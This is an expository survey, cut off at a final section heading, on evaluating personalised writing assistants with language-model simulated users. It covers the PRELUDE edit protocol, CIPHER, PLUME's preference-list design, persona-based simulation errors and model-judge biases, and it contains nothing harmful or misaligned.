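# Using a Language Model as a Simulated User to Evaluate Personalised Writing

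## What a simulated user is and why writing research uses one

A simulated user is a language model (a program such as GPT-4, which writes text in answer to written instructions) that a researcher has prompted to act as a person with given preferences. Researchers use simulated users to test writing assistants, which draft emails, summaries and other texts and are meant to adapt to each user. The simulated user takes the place of a real one, editing or rating the assistant's drafts according to the preferences in its prompt. The assistant can learn from this feedback, and the researcher can measure whether the learning works.

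Personalised writing is text that fits one person's preferences, such as those about tone, length and format. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) used short Wikipedia articles, including one about a 300-page iPhone bill. Suppose two people want a summary of that article. One is preparing a children's television segment in which a presenter will read the summary aloud, so it needs simple words and a fun story. The other is writing for bosses who get hundreds of memos a day and need all the facts in under 30 seconds of reading. No single summary suits both people, so an assistant that always writes the same competent paragraph leaves each of them to make the same kinds of edits every time.

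*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons why asking users to state their preferences in advance often fails. Preferences change with the occasion (an informal email to a relative, a formal one to a colleague), and users may not know all their preferences or may leave them out of the request. A latent preference is one that drives what the user does with a draft but that the assistant cannot see. In a simulation, it is a short description that the researcher puts into the simulated user's prompt and keeps from the assistant. The inferred preference is the assistant's own description of what the user wants.

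### Why data on individuals are scarce

Developers already have large preference datasets, in which people rate a model's responses or choose between them, but few help with personalisation. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, note that three of them, UltraFeedback, Anthropic HH and HelpSteer3, do not link their annotations to individual users. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the HH dataset holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, but nobody can look up who made each one.

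Datasets that identify which person gave each rating hold little data per person. PRISM, a collection of ratings that 1,500 people gave to chatbot replies, has a median of 6 conversations and 19 comparisons per person. The newer Community Alignment dataset reaches 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to estimate individual tastes from PRISM. Participants differed in stable ways, most of all in how much they cared about length, but six conversations were too few to estimate those differences well. Information about a person improved the prediction of their other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants pooled improved it by 1.11. The data also consist of reactions to chat replies, which are not quite the same as reactions to a draft of one's own email.

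*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the worry about this shortage "valid but overstated", arguing that a handful of examples and some well-chosen questions can replace exhaustive annotation. These may be enough for an assistant to adapt, but they help less with testing, because somebody still has to react to what the adapted assistant writes.

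Another possible source is what people have already written. The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) describes two benchmarks (standard tests) that use it. LaMP tests a system on short texts, such as headlines or email subject lines, and LongLaMP on longer ones, such as product reviews. Both measure how closely the system reproduces a given user's writing but don't record what the user thinks of a draft, which can differ. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts of wedding vows, apology letters and similar texts until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The edited texts stayed closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing, yet the participants found both equally representative of their style. A researcher who had only the participants' old writing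 for comparison would have scored the edited texts as failures.

Evaluating an adaptive assistant also takes many rounds. The assistant has to meet the same user repeatedly, and its next draft depends on how the user reacted to the last one, so reactions to an older version of the assistant cannot simply be reused for a new one. Gao and colleagues compared twelve variants, counting different settings of one method, on two tasks, with three runs of 200 rounds each, for a total of 14,400 rounds. Participants in Gröner and Chiou's study took 28 minutes on average over ten short summaries. At that pace, the whole comparison would take people almost 680 hours.

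A simulated user can complete a whole evaluation for the cost of the computation. The researcher also knows the simulated user's preferences and can check the assistant's guess against them. This is not possible with a real person, because the researcher has no true description of what that person wants. Simulation has therefore become the normal way to test these methods. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports that most evaluations of personalisation have relied on synthetic personas, conversations or judges.

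Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that synthetic preference data are perfectly consistent by construction, whereas people contradict themselves, particularly when they have no strong views or the options hardly differ. They also relay the usual defence of simulation, that it need not be perfect to help researchers develop better methods. This defence is strongest when simulation is used to rule out poor methods, because a method that cannot learn one fixed, perfectly consistent preference is unlikely to learn one that wavers. Success with a simulated user is weaker evidence that a method will work for real people.

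### The basic loop

Most of the experiments that matter here are variations on one procedure, which Gao and colleagues set out formally:

1. A task arrives, such as an article to summarise or notes to turn into an email.
2. The assistant writes a draft, using whatever it has inferred about this user so far. In the first round it has nothing to go on.
3. The simulated user responds to the draft in line with its latent preference.
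4. The assistant updates its record of the user.
5. The next task arrives, from the same user.

Suppose the simulated user's latent preference is for brief summaries in bullet points. The assistant's first summary is a paragraph, and the simulated user edits it into a short list. The assistant then prompts its own language model to explain the change, stores the answer ("prefers bullet points") and adds it to the instructions for the next draft. It can instead include the earlier drafts and revisions in the prompt as examples, which is called in-context learning. Neither method retrains the model.

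Gao and colleagues score the loop by the work it leaves to the user. If *y*ₜ is the assistant's draft in round *t* and *y*′ₜ is the user's revision, the cost of the round is

*c*ₜ = Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*′ₜ)

where Δ is the edit distance: the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A draft that the user leaves alone costs nothing. Over *T* rounds the assistant should keep the sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T as low as possible. Every round counts towards the total, the early clumsy ones included, because there is no separate training period.

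A total like this is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare it with totals from two other conditions. In the no-learning baseline, the assistant never adapts. In the oracle condition, the researcher tells the assistant the user's latent preference. Even an oracle can add to the total, since a model may know that the user wants playful language and still write it badly. An assistant that learns something useful should have a total between these two.

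### Edits, completions and judgements

The simulated user's task in step 3 varies between studies. In PRELUDE, the framework of Gao and colleagues, for example, it edits the draft. Edits are a natural thing to learn from because real users of writing assistants already make them. But they are also ambiguous, because a person may leave a draft untouched out of satisfaction or laziness.

The simulated user may instead write a completion, which is its own text for the same task, without starting from the assistant's draft. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, built their benchmark PLUME this way so that the draft could not influence the user's writing. The drawback is that someone who asks an assistant for a summary would usually rather not write one.

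A simulated user may instead give a judgement, in the form of a comment, a score or a choice between texts. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) includes prompts for two of these. In one, the model writes the user's next chat message, which comments on the assistant's response only where it relates to the user's profile and does not answer the original request. In the other, the model picks the response that this user would prefer. A simulated user whose task is to judge text is a simulated rater. Judgements take the least effort from a real person, but a choice without an explanation also gives the assistant the least information about what to change.

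### Assistant, simulated user and judge

A single experiment may use a language model in three roles. The assistant writes drafts, and the simulated user reacts to them in character. The judge takes no part in this exchange and scores the outcome, for instance by rating how well a text satisfies the user's latent preference or how closely the inferred preference matches the latent one. Unlike a simulated rater, the judge does not play the user.

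Researchers often give several of these roles to one model. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 as both assistant and user, and Gröner and Chiou did the same with GPT-4o. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used GPT-4o as the user throughout and as one of four assistants. They also used a language model as a judge.

Using the same model as both writer and simulated user is a problem because both copies have the same writing habits. When GPT-4o revises a summary for busy managers, it revises towards GPT-4o's usual style for managers, and a draft by GPT-4o may already be close to that style. Gröner and Chiou saw signs of this. For their audience of managers and chief executives, an assistant that learned nothing did about as well with the simulated user as the ones that adapted. This could mean that managers need no personalisation, but it could equally mean that the model's default style suits a simulated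 user built on the same model.

Shared habits can distort the judging as well. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied customer-service agents and found that a judge favoured agents from its own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The choice of simulated customer mattered much less. When they replaced an Anthropic model with an OpenAI one in that role, the correlation between the judge's ranking of 25 agents and the ranking by verified success moved only from 0.94 to 0.93. This encouraging result does not transfer easily to writing. A database can show whether a customer-service agent changed a booking, but in a writing experiment the simulated user's reaction is itself the standard, and there is often no independent record to check it against.

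*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a judge inflates the scores of a model that learned from data generated by a model related to the judge. An assistant that learns from a simulated user's edits could have its scores inflated in a similar way if a model from the simulated user's family scores it. How much of the measured favouritism is real is still disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier measurements confuse favouritism with a judge's difficulty in assessing responses to questions it could not have answered itself.

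Using a different model family for each role is a sensible but incomplete precaution. *Cultivating Pluralism* found that responses from 21 different models varied little in the values they expressed. If models also share defaults in style, using different families will not remove them.

### Own and assigned preferences

In many studies that check a simulated user against people, the people follow a preference the researchers assigned rather than their own. Gao and colleagues gave their human editors a written preference and told them to edit towards it. Gröner and Chiou's 30 participants revised summaries for an audience that the researchers had chosen. Assigning preferences simplifies the comparison, since the person and the simulated user work from much the same description and any difference must come from how they carry it out.

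A study with assigned preferences leaves out the step in which people describe their own taste. The participants in Baumler and colleagues' study had no description to follow; they edited until the text sounded right to them. People are not very good at putting their own preferences into words. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they went on to rate 29,347 responses. Features that the survey had never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about. Specific complaints were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. A simulated user that follows a profile faithfully may therefore still be a poor copy of the person who wrote it. A study with assigned preferences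 cannot detect this, even if the simulated users and the people agree closely.

Comparisons based on people's own preferences are rarer, and their results are mixed. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk with four models, some of them personalised, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the four models, but they agreed with individual participants' choices far less than people agree with themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human annotators found personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated the personalised ones higher. These studies leave open when a result obtained with a simulated user holds for people.

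## Writing down the preferences the simulated user will hold

The researcher first decides what to put in the simulated user's prompt. The four common options are a short list of style preferences, a target audience, a demographic persona, and a profile that draws on a real person's history. They differ most in how much the researcher knows about what the simulated user wants. A list is itself the latent preference, so the researcher knows all of it, whereas a persona leaves the model to fill in most of the preference.

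### Lists of style preferences

For PRELUDE, Gao and colleagues wrote the simulated user's preferences as nine lists, five for summaries and four for emails, and matched each list to the kind of document the assistant works from.

| Document | Situation | Latent preference |
|---|---|---|
| *Summaries* | | |
| News article | Telling children about politics | targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive |
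| Reddit post | Developing a fictional character | second person narrative, brief, show emotions, invoke personal reflection, immersive |
| Wikipedia page | Taking notes | bullet points, parallel structure, brief |
| Paper abstract | Promoting the paper | tweet style, simple English, inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis |
| Movie review | Getting the main opinions fast | question answering style, direct, concise |
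| *Emails* | | |
| Personal problem | Writing to friends | informal, conversational, short, no closing |
| Paper review | Reviewing a colleague's work | casual tone, positive, clear, call to action |
| Paper tweet | Networking with researchers | engaging, personalized, professional tone, thankful closing |
| Paper summary | Reporting to superiors | structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing |

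The same simulated user therefore wants bullet points for an encyclopedia page and questions with answers for a movie review. In each round, the simulated user's prompt contains the list of preferences for the document's source. The assistant sees the document but not the source label. Each run of 200 rounds uses the sources equally, with 40 documents from each source for summaries and 50 for emails. An assistant that pools everything it learns will end up with a description of preferences that includes both emojis and parallel structure.

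This is realistic, but it makes failures harder to interpret. The assistant may have misread the edits, or it may have applied what it correctly learned from them to the wrong kind of document. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Their benchmark, PLUME, keeps PRELUDE's tasks and document types but assigns each type to a different user, and the assistant is told which user it is writing for.

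PRELUDE's pairings of preferences with document types also make some preferences easy to guess. An assistant will probably write an email to a friend about a personal problem informally, even if it has learned nothing about the user. Researchers can make the preferences harder to guess by assigning the lists to document types at random.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also object to the lists themselves. Four of the five summary lists include "short", "brief" or "concise", so an assistant that learns only to be brief will get some credit almost everywhere, without distinguishing one kind of document from another. Other components hardly affect the text. It is unclear what "skillful foreshadowing" would look like in a summary of a paper abstract, and a model writes clearly whether or not it is asked to be "clear".

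The lists also differ in complexity. The list for news articles has six components and the list for movie reviews has only three, so a low score on news may just mean that there was more to learn. This problem affects only the summaries, because each of the four email lists has four components.

### Preferences the model satisfies by default

"Clear" is a reasonable thing for a user to want, but it is no use in a test. Suppose a judge scores a text on each of *k* components, from −2 (the text clearly contradicts it) to +2 (the text clearly exhibits it), and averages the scores, as PLUME does. The difference between assistants A and B is then

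(1/*k*) · Σᵢ (*s*ᵢᴬ − *s*ᵢᴮ)

where *s*ᵢᴬ is A's score on component *i*. If every model satisfies a component by default, both assistants get the same score on it and the component adds nothing to the sum. It still counts towards *k*, however, so it shrinks the difference that the other components produce. A list in which half the components are defaults halves every difference between assistants, while the random variation from one draft to the next need not shrink with it.

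A better list of preferences leaves more room to measure learning. In PLUME, averaged over four models and both tasks, an assistant with no information about the user scored −1.00 and an oracle scored 1.83. The default text thus went against the users' preferences more often than it met them, and a method that learns could improve on it by up to 2.83 points. If half the components had been preferences that the assistant met by default, with everyone scoring 1.83 on them, the uninformed assistant would have scored about 0.4 overall and the gap would have fallen to about 1.4.

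Edits have the same weakness, because the assistant learns nothing from a draft that already satisfies the simulated user. Wrongly inferring a preference that matches the model's default style also has little effect on the scores. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that assistants sometimes inferred "be concise and direct" for users who had no such preference. Removing the error barely changed the scores, because the models wrote concisely and directly anyway.

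### Four rules and a worked example

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rewrote the lists for PLUME according to four rules:

1. Every list has the same number of components.
2. Within a task, all lists share a structure.
3. Components are as independent of one another as possible. They should not overlap, as "write in the style of old-timey radio" and "use archaic language" do, or conflict, as emojis and a formal tone do.
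4. No component matches the model's default behaviour. A text written without the preference should score lower on it than a text written with it.

PRELUDE's list for paper abstracts breaks several of these. The rewriting below is an illustration and does not reproduce PLUME's own list. It starts from

*tweet style, simple English, inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis*

and takes the fourth rule first, because that rule can remove components and so change the count. The researcher has the assistant summarise a few dozen abstracts with no preference and then with each component in turn, and compares the scores. This test catches vague components as well as default ones, since neither makes a measurable difference. "Skillful foreshadowing" would probably fail. The purpose of this summary is to attract readers, so "ends by hinting at the result without giving it" keeps the idea in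 a form that a judge can check, and a default summary would simply give the result. "Inquisitive" becomes "opens with a question". If "simple English" turns out to be what the model writes anyway, "explains the method with a comparison from cooking" can take its place. The list is now

*tweet style, comparison from cooking, opens with a question, ends by hinting at the result, with emojis*

The third rule excludes the emoji component. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave a user the preference "write in the style of a tweet", assistants often approximated it as something like "use emojis for emphasis". A model that writes a tweet is therefore likely to add emojis unprompted, so the two components would reward the same behaviour twice.

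The second rule calls for a structure that the other summary lists can share. The remaining components suggest one: format, opening, comparison, ending. The list for encyclopedia pages could then be "bullet points, opens with a date, comparisons from sport, ends with a joke". Every list now has four components, which takes care of the first rule, and the finished list for abstracts reads

*tweet style, opens with a question, comparison from cooking, ends by hinting at the result*

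The researcher should also keep the components in a fixed order. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that sorting the components of an inferred preference by length, instead of leaving them in the model's order, cut average performance by 11%.

The new list makes a better test, but the simulated user is less typical. Many real people want clear, brief summaries, and the fourth rule excludes that preference because a model already writes that way. PLUME can therefore show whether a method can learn a preference, but the gap between −1.00 and 1.83 is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would gain from personalisation. Most people's preferences are probably closer to the model's default style than a preference for old-timey radio is.

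The choice of lists can also affect which method scores higher. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared in-context learning with their own method, PROSE, which infers a written description of the user's preferences and refines it over several attempts. With GPT-4o as the assistant, in-context learning scored 1.32 and PROSE 1.35. In-context learning did best on lists with strong demands on format, such as the tweet, while PROSE did best where tone mattered more, as with a user who wanted paper reviews to "be sharply critical". A few more lists about format could have reversed the order. Researchers should therefore report results for each list as well as the average, especially when the same team designed both the lists and the method. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues do this, and they encourage others to try different lists.

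### Audiences

A researcher can instead tell the simulated user whom the text is for, as Gröner and Chiou did with their children's television segment and their busy managers. One sentence about an audience implies many features of style that a list would leave out, and gives a reason for them. This helps when human participants have to follow the same description, because most people can picture a presenter reading to children more easily than keep six adjectives in mind.

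The disadvantage is that the researcher no longer knows exactly which preferences the simulated user holds. "For young children" might mean short sentences, a story, or a cheerful tone, depending on how the model interprets it. An assistant that runs on the same model will probably interpret it the same way. The assistant's default style may also suit the audience already, as it perhaps does for the managers. Adding a measurable requirement to the description helps with both problems. For instance, a researcher can check the managers' 30-second reading limit without using a model.

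### Demographic personas

A persona describes who the user is, such as a 67-year-old retired nurse from Ohio. Personas are easy to produce in large numbers, and a researcher can use census figures to match the simulated users to a population's demographics. But this persona doesn't determine whether the nurse likes bullet points, so the model has to supply a preference from whatever it associates with age, job and place.

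Survey researchers would like to replace expensive respondents with simulated ones, so they have tested how well language models imitate people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports an experiment in which the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared the answers of digital twins with the results of high-quality opinion polls. Digital twins are language models that receive rich information about one particular person in order to mimic that person (*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same study, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

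Other comparisons show how large such errors can be. In an earlier Verasight test, described in the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the population on common political questions. Within subgroups the average error was 10 points, and for the smallest it could reach 30. The survey platform Prolific questioned 996 Americans and then simulated them. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, using demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall result. Both companies sell access to human respondents, so they have an interest in finding simulated ones inaccurate.

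However, an academic study, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to technology use. Using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for particular groups. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with less education or lower incomes. They exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified correctly which groups differed most.

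The sizes of these errors do not carry over to writing style, because choosing an answer about crime or employment is a different task from editing an email, but the type of error could well carry over. Suppose 60% of older people and 50% of younger people prefer formal emails. A model that exaggerates this difference might make nearly every older simulated user prefer formal emails and nearly every younger one prefer informal emails. An assistant that guessed formality from age would then look excellent in the simulation, but it would be wrong for 40% of older people and half of younger people. Models might instead understate differences in style, in which case the simulation would make personalisation look less useful than it is. Ratto's results are not enough to predict which error to expect, so finding out would require asking people.

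Personas are therefore a bad basis for claims about who benefits from an assistant, especially claims about the groups that models represent worst. Testing whether an assistant can learn a preference does not require a representative user, so a persona could be used, but a list of preferences is better because it gives the researcher something definite to check the assistant against.

### Profiles from a person's history

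The remaining option is to infer the preferences from what a real person has done. A history of choices, ratings or comments can reveal preferences that no researcher would have thought to list and that the person might not have mentioned. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) uses such histories to personalise short stories. Although PREFINE is a writing system rather than a test of one, the paper describes in detail how to turn a history into a simulated user.

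The system first writes a story from a one-sentence premise, with no information about the reader. A language model in the role of an expert then reads the reader's history and describes their tastes. A second prompt turns this description into a simulated user who critiques drafts. This critic writes a rubric of three to five criteria that reflect the reader's tastes rather than general qualities such as coherence or grammar. It scores the story on each criterion, explains the scores and suggests changes, and another prompt revises the story accordingly. The cycle runs up to seven times. Llama 3.3 70B plays every role.

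Ueda and Takayanagi tested PREFINE on two datasets. In PerDOC, each reader's history is a single choice between two plots on a criterion such as surprise or a satisfying ending. In PerMPST, it is four of the reader's movie reviews, each with a synopsis and a rating out of ten. Automatic judges estimated which stories each reader would like.

On PerDOC, PREFINE's stories won 98% of comparisons with unpersonalised stories, 83% with stories that the model had revised using a fixed rubric for general quality, and 67% with stories from a model that had the reader's history in its prompt. PREFINE's own rubric accounted for much of this advantage. The full system won 69% of comparisons with a version that lacked the rubric, but only 51% with a version that kept the rubric and gave the critic the raw history instead of the written description.

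The movie reviews do not support the same conclusion. PREFINE's stories scored 7.49 out of ten, against 7.25 for unpersonalised stories and 7.23 for the model with the history in its prompt. The rubric does not seem to explain this small gain, because a version whose critic had the raw history and no rubric scored 7.53. Only one of Ueda and Takayanagi's two datasets supports their claim that user-specific rubrics are critical to personalisation. In their human evaluation, 14 graduate students rated stories written for them and also favoured PREFINE's.

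A rubric built from a person's history has a practical advantage over a persona in evaluation because, like a list, it breaks a taste into components that a judge can score. Unlike the items in a list, these components are a model's guesses about the person, and a single choice between two plots is little evidence to guess from. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues saw assistants infer preferences that fitted only one passage, such as "include personal details about characters", so they check each inferred component against the user's other writing samples and drop those without support. Anyone building a simulated user from a history can do the same if the history is long enough to hold some of it back. They can also use the held-back part to test whether the profile predicts choices it was not built from, which is a harder test than whether it sounds plausible.

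If the person is still available, the researcher can show them the rubric. Ueda and Takayanagi asked their participants to rate how well the generated criteria suited them. This takes minutes, but it isn't possible in a study that uses old movie reviews.

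## Having the simulated user edit a draft

The edit-based procedure comes from PRELUDE, which Gao and colleagues published together with CIPHER, a method for learning preferences from edits. They tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as the simulated user. Later studies have reused PRELUDE's tasks and its way of simulating an editor, so its design choices affect their results too.

### The protocol

PRELUDE adds two preference descriptions to the basic loop, one for the simulated user's latent preference *f*⋆ₜ and one for the assistant's inferred preference *f*ₜ. In round *t*, the user presents a context *x*ₜ, either an article to summarise or notes for an email. The assistant infers *f*ₜ from *x*ₜ and the earlier rounds, and uses it to write the draft *y*ₜ. The simulated user then edits the draft into *y*′ₜ according to *f*⋆ₜ. The cost *c*ₜ is still the edit distance between *y*ₜ and *y*′ₜ, and the score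 is the total cost over *T* = 200 rounds.

The protocol assumes that the latent preference drives every edit, and that an assistant which inferred it exactly would cause the fewest possible edits. Real users also correct mistakes and add things the assistant could not have known, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may make edits that don't fit their own preferences. In the simulation, the first assumption is close to true by construction, because the simulated user has only the latent preference to guide its edits.

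The assistant's model stays frozen, so whatever the assistant learns has to fit into its prompt. Gao and colleagues chose this because retraining a model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could invalidate the original model's safety testing.

### A simulated user that checks before it edits

Gao and colleagues simulated an editor in the obvious way, by giving GPT-4 the draft and the preference and asking for a revision. GPT-4 always made edits, even to drafts that already satisfied the preference. An assistant facing such a user can never reach zero edits, and it learns from some edits that change things it got right.

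They therefore split the job into two prompts. GPT-4 first receives the article, the draft and the latent preference, and answers yes or no to whether the summary is good for a person "who would love to use the following style". If it answers yes, the draft stands and the round counts as having no edits. If it answers no, a second prompt gives GPT-4 the draft and the preference and asks it to revise the draft to meet "your style". The prompts for emails differ only slightly.

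The second prompt leaves out the article, so the simulated user can shorten a summary or turn it into bullet points but has no source for facts that the draft omitted. PRELUDE's edits are therefore almost entirely about style, which makes them easier to learn from than the mix of corrections, additions and rewording that a person would produce.

The yes-or-no check has a large effect on the scores. The average cost of a round is

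average cost = *r* × *m*

where *r* is the share of drafts that fail the check and *m* is the average size of an edit when there is one. Suppose that a revision changes 150 tokens on average and that the oracle's drafts fail one time in five. The oracle's average cost is then 0.2 × 150 = 30 tokens. Without the check it would be 150, for exactly the same drafts.

Gröner and Chiou found the same problem with GPT-4o. When they skipped the check, the simulated user rewrote summaries that already suited the audience, and the differences between the methods under test shrank. In one example, the assistant's draft about the .io internet domain for a children's programme greeted the "awesome explorers of the digital world". The simulated user replaced it with a new text that greeted the "little adventurers of the digital playground" and had thirteen emojis instead of twelve. Some of the changes made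 the story simpler for a small child, but most exchanged one playful phrase for another. Gröner and Chiou suggest that the model's randomness setting was partly responsible.

*PREDICT* (2024), an earlier paper by the team behind PLUME, pointed out that the check's yes-or-no answer is ambiguous when a draft meets only part of the preference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues later gave the example of a draft that satisfies 65% of the preference and one that satisfies all of it. Both may pass, and both then have an edit cost of zero, so the assistant has no incentive to improve the first draft and receives no edit showing how. How much an assistant can learn in PRELUDE therefore depends on how strictly GPT-4 applies the check, which nobody sets directly.

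### One round by hand

This example uses the latent preference for encyclopedia pages, "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and a page about Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic, one of Gao and colleagues' example documents. The texts here are invented and far shorter than real ones. Each word or bullet counts as one token, and line breaks do not count.

In the first round *f*₁ is empty, and the assistant writes the draft *y*₁:

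*The city dates from 1502 and lies on the north coast*

GPT-4 answers that this is not good for someone who loves bullet points. It then receives the second prompt and produces *y*′₁:

*• Dates from 1502 • On the north coast*

Turning the draft into the revision takes two deletions ("The" and "and") and four replacements ("city" and "lies" with bullets, "dates" with "Dates", and "on" with "On"). Six operations is the minimum, because only five of the draft's eleven tokens ("from", "1502", "the", "north", "coast") can stay, so the cost *c*₁ is 6. Two of the six operations only change a capital letter but count as much as changing the date would, so edit distance is at best a rough measure of effort.

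Gao and colleagues also report a normalised edit distance, which is the distance divided by the length of the longer text. Here it is 6/11, or about 0.55. It cannot exceed 1, so a few very long documents cannot dominate the average.

If the assistant infers from this edit that the user likes short bullet points, the simulated user may accept its summary of the next encyclopedia page without editing it.

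### How CIPHER learns from the edits

CIPHER has to infer the user's preference without being given the type of document. It stores earlier documents, each with the preference it inferred at the time, and follows five steps in every round.

1. **Retrieve.** A small language model turns the new document into a vector *u*, a list of numbers that represents its content. CIPHER compares *u* with the vector *v* of each earlier document by cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is higher the more alike the documents are. It picks the *k* most similar ones.
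2. **Combine.** If *k* is greater than 1, GPT-4 condenses the *k* stored preferences into a short phrase with the most common ones. This is *f*ₜ.
3. **Draft.** GPT-4 writes the summary or email for a user who prefers *f*ₜ.
4. **Infer.** If the edit cost exceeds a small threshold δ, GPT-4 compares the draft with the revision and describes the preference behind the changes. If the cost is at or below δ, CIPHER keeps *f*ₜ as it is.
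5. **Store.** The document's vector and the resulting preference go into the memory.

Gao and colleagues tried two values of *k*, 1 and 5, and two models for computing the vectors, BERT and MPNET. CIPHER-5-MPNET, for example, retrieves five documents using MPNET.

The fourth step has a threshold because a model that has to explain an edit of almost nothing will conclude that the user has no preference, when in fact the draft met it. The drawback is that when a draft passes, CIPHER stores everything in *f*ₜ as confirmed, including any wrong guesses. The published examples of learned preferences look consistent with this. For paper abstracts, where the simulated user wanted a tweet in simple English, the inferred preference mentioned bullet points in round 20 and still did in round 193. By round 111 it also included the word "whimsical", which appears in none of the latent preferences.

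The prompt for the fourth step probably held CIPHER back too. Under it, GPT-4 must answer in a short phrase and recommend only preferences that are "widely used". That instruction is odd for a method meant to learn one user's particular preferences, and it may help explain why Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found such descriptions too generic.

### Results with the simulated user

Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with several simpler methods. Two of them keep one description of the user for all documents: the first infers it from the opening five rounds and never changes it, while the second infers it again in every round from all edits so far. In-context learning takes its examples from the five most similar documents. All figures are averages over three runs, and the share of the gap closed is

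(cost without learning − cost of the method) / (cost without learning − cost of the oracle)

| Method | Summaries: total cost | Per round | Gap closed | Emails: total cost | Per round | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 241 | 0% | 31,103 | 156 | 0% |
| One description, first five rounds | 65,218 | 326 | −41% | 24,562 | 123 | 22% |
| One description, all rounds | 57,915 | 290 | −23% | 26,852 | 134 | 15% |
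| In-context learning (MPNET) | 38,560 | 193 | 23% | 32,405 | 162 | −4% |
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 32,974 | 165 | 37% | 10,058 | 50 | 72% |
| CIPHER-5-BERT | 35,811 | 179 | 30% | 8,391 | 42 | 78% |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 33 | 100% | 1,851 | 9 | 100% |

The best version of CIPHER closed 37% of the gap between no learning and the oracle for summaries, and 78% for emails. Gao and colleagues report lower savings, 31% and 73%, because they count all the editing done without learning, including edits that even the oracle could not prevent. Picking the best of four versions for each task slightly overstates how well the method works, but even the weakest version closed 25% of the gap for summaries and 63% for emails, more than any of the simpler methods. CIPHER also processed fewer tokens than in-context learning. For summaries, CIPHER-5-MPNET processed about 300,000 tokens per run, compared with 800,000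 for in-context learning with the same retrieval model.

When the assistant learned a single description for all documents, its summaries were worse than with no learning. If an assistant learns to write for children and then summarises a movie review in that style, the simulated user has to change more than it would in a neutral paragraph.

CIPHER's drafts passed the check only slightly more often as the rounds went on, so much of the reduction in editing came from smaller edits. Gao and colleagues read through the failures on summaries and found that most arose when GPT-4 inferred a preference from an edit. It tended to miss "brief" and "short sentences", and often missed that the user had changed a text to the second person. Retrieval worked better, as 76% of the documents CIPHER-5-MPNET retrieved came from the same source as the new one.

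The email results are harder to explain. Only about 26% of the retrieved documents came from the right source, which is about what random picking would achieve with four equally common sources. CIPHER still closed most of the gap, so it cannot have done so by matching each email to earlier emails of the same kind.

The most likely explanation is that the email preferences are easy to satisfy. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran PRELUDE and scored the texts on PLUME's scale from −2 to +2. Emails scored 0.86 when written without any preference and 1.57 when written by the oracle, while summaries scored −0.74 and 1.62 respectively. A preference learned from the wrong kind of email may therefore do little harm, because the four lists describe much the same polite and readable message. This does not explain why CIPHER did so much better on emails than the methods with a single description. CIPHER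 may have benefited from keeping whatever descriptions had already produced an acceptable email, but the published results are not enough to tell.

The rerun also shows how much hiding the document source matters, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues told every method the source. CIPHER-5 then closed 69% of the gap for summaries, up from 30–37% in the original, and 74% for emails, about the same as before. Knowing the source helped with summaries, where preferences conflict between sources, but made no visible difference for emails, where they are alike. The comparison is loose, since the simulated user was now GPT-4o and the results varied widely between runs (CIPHER-5's average edit distance for summaries was 34 tokens, with a standard error of 20). PROSE, their own method, closed 92% of the gap for summaries but did no better than CIPHER on emails.

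### What the oracle and the no-learning baseline establish

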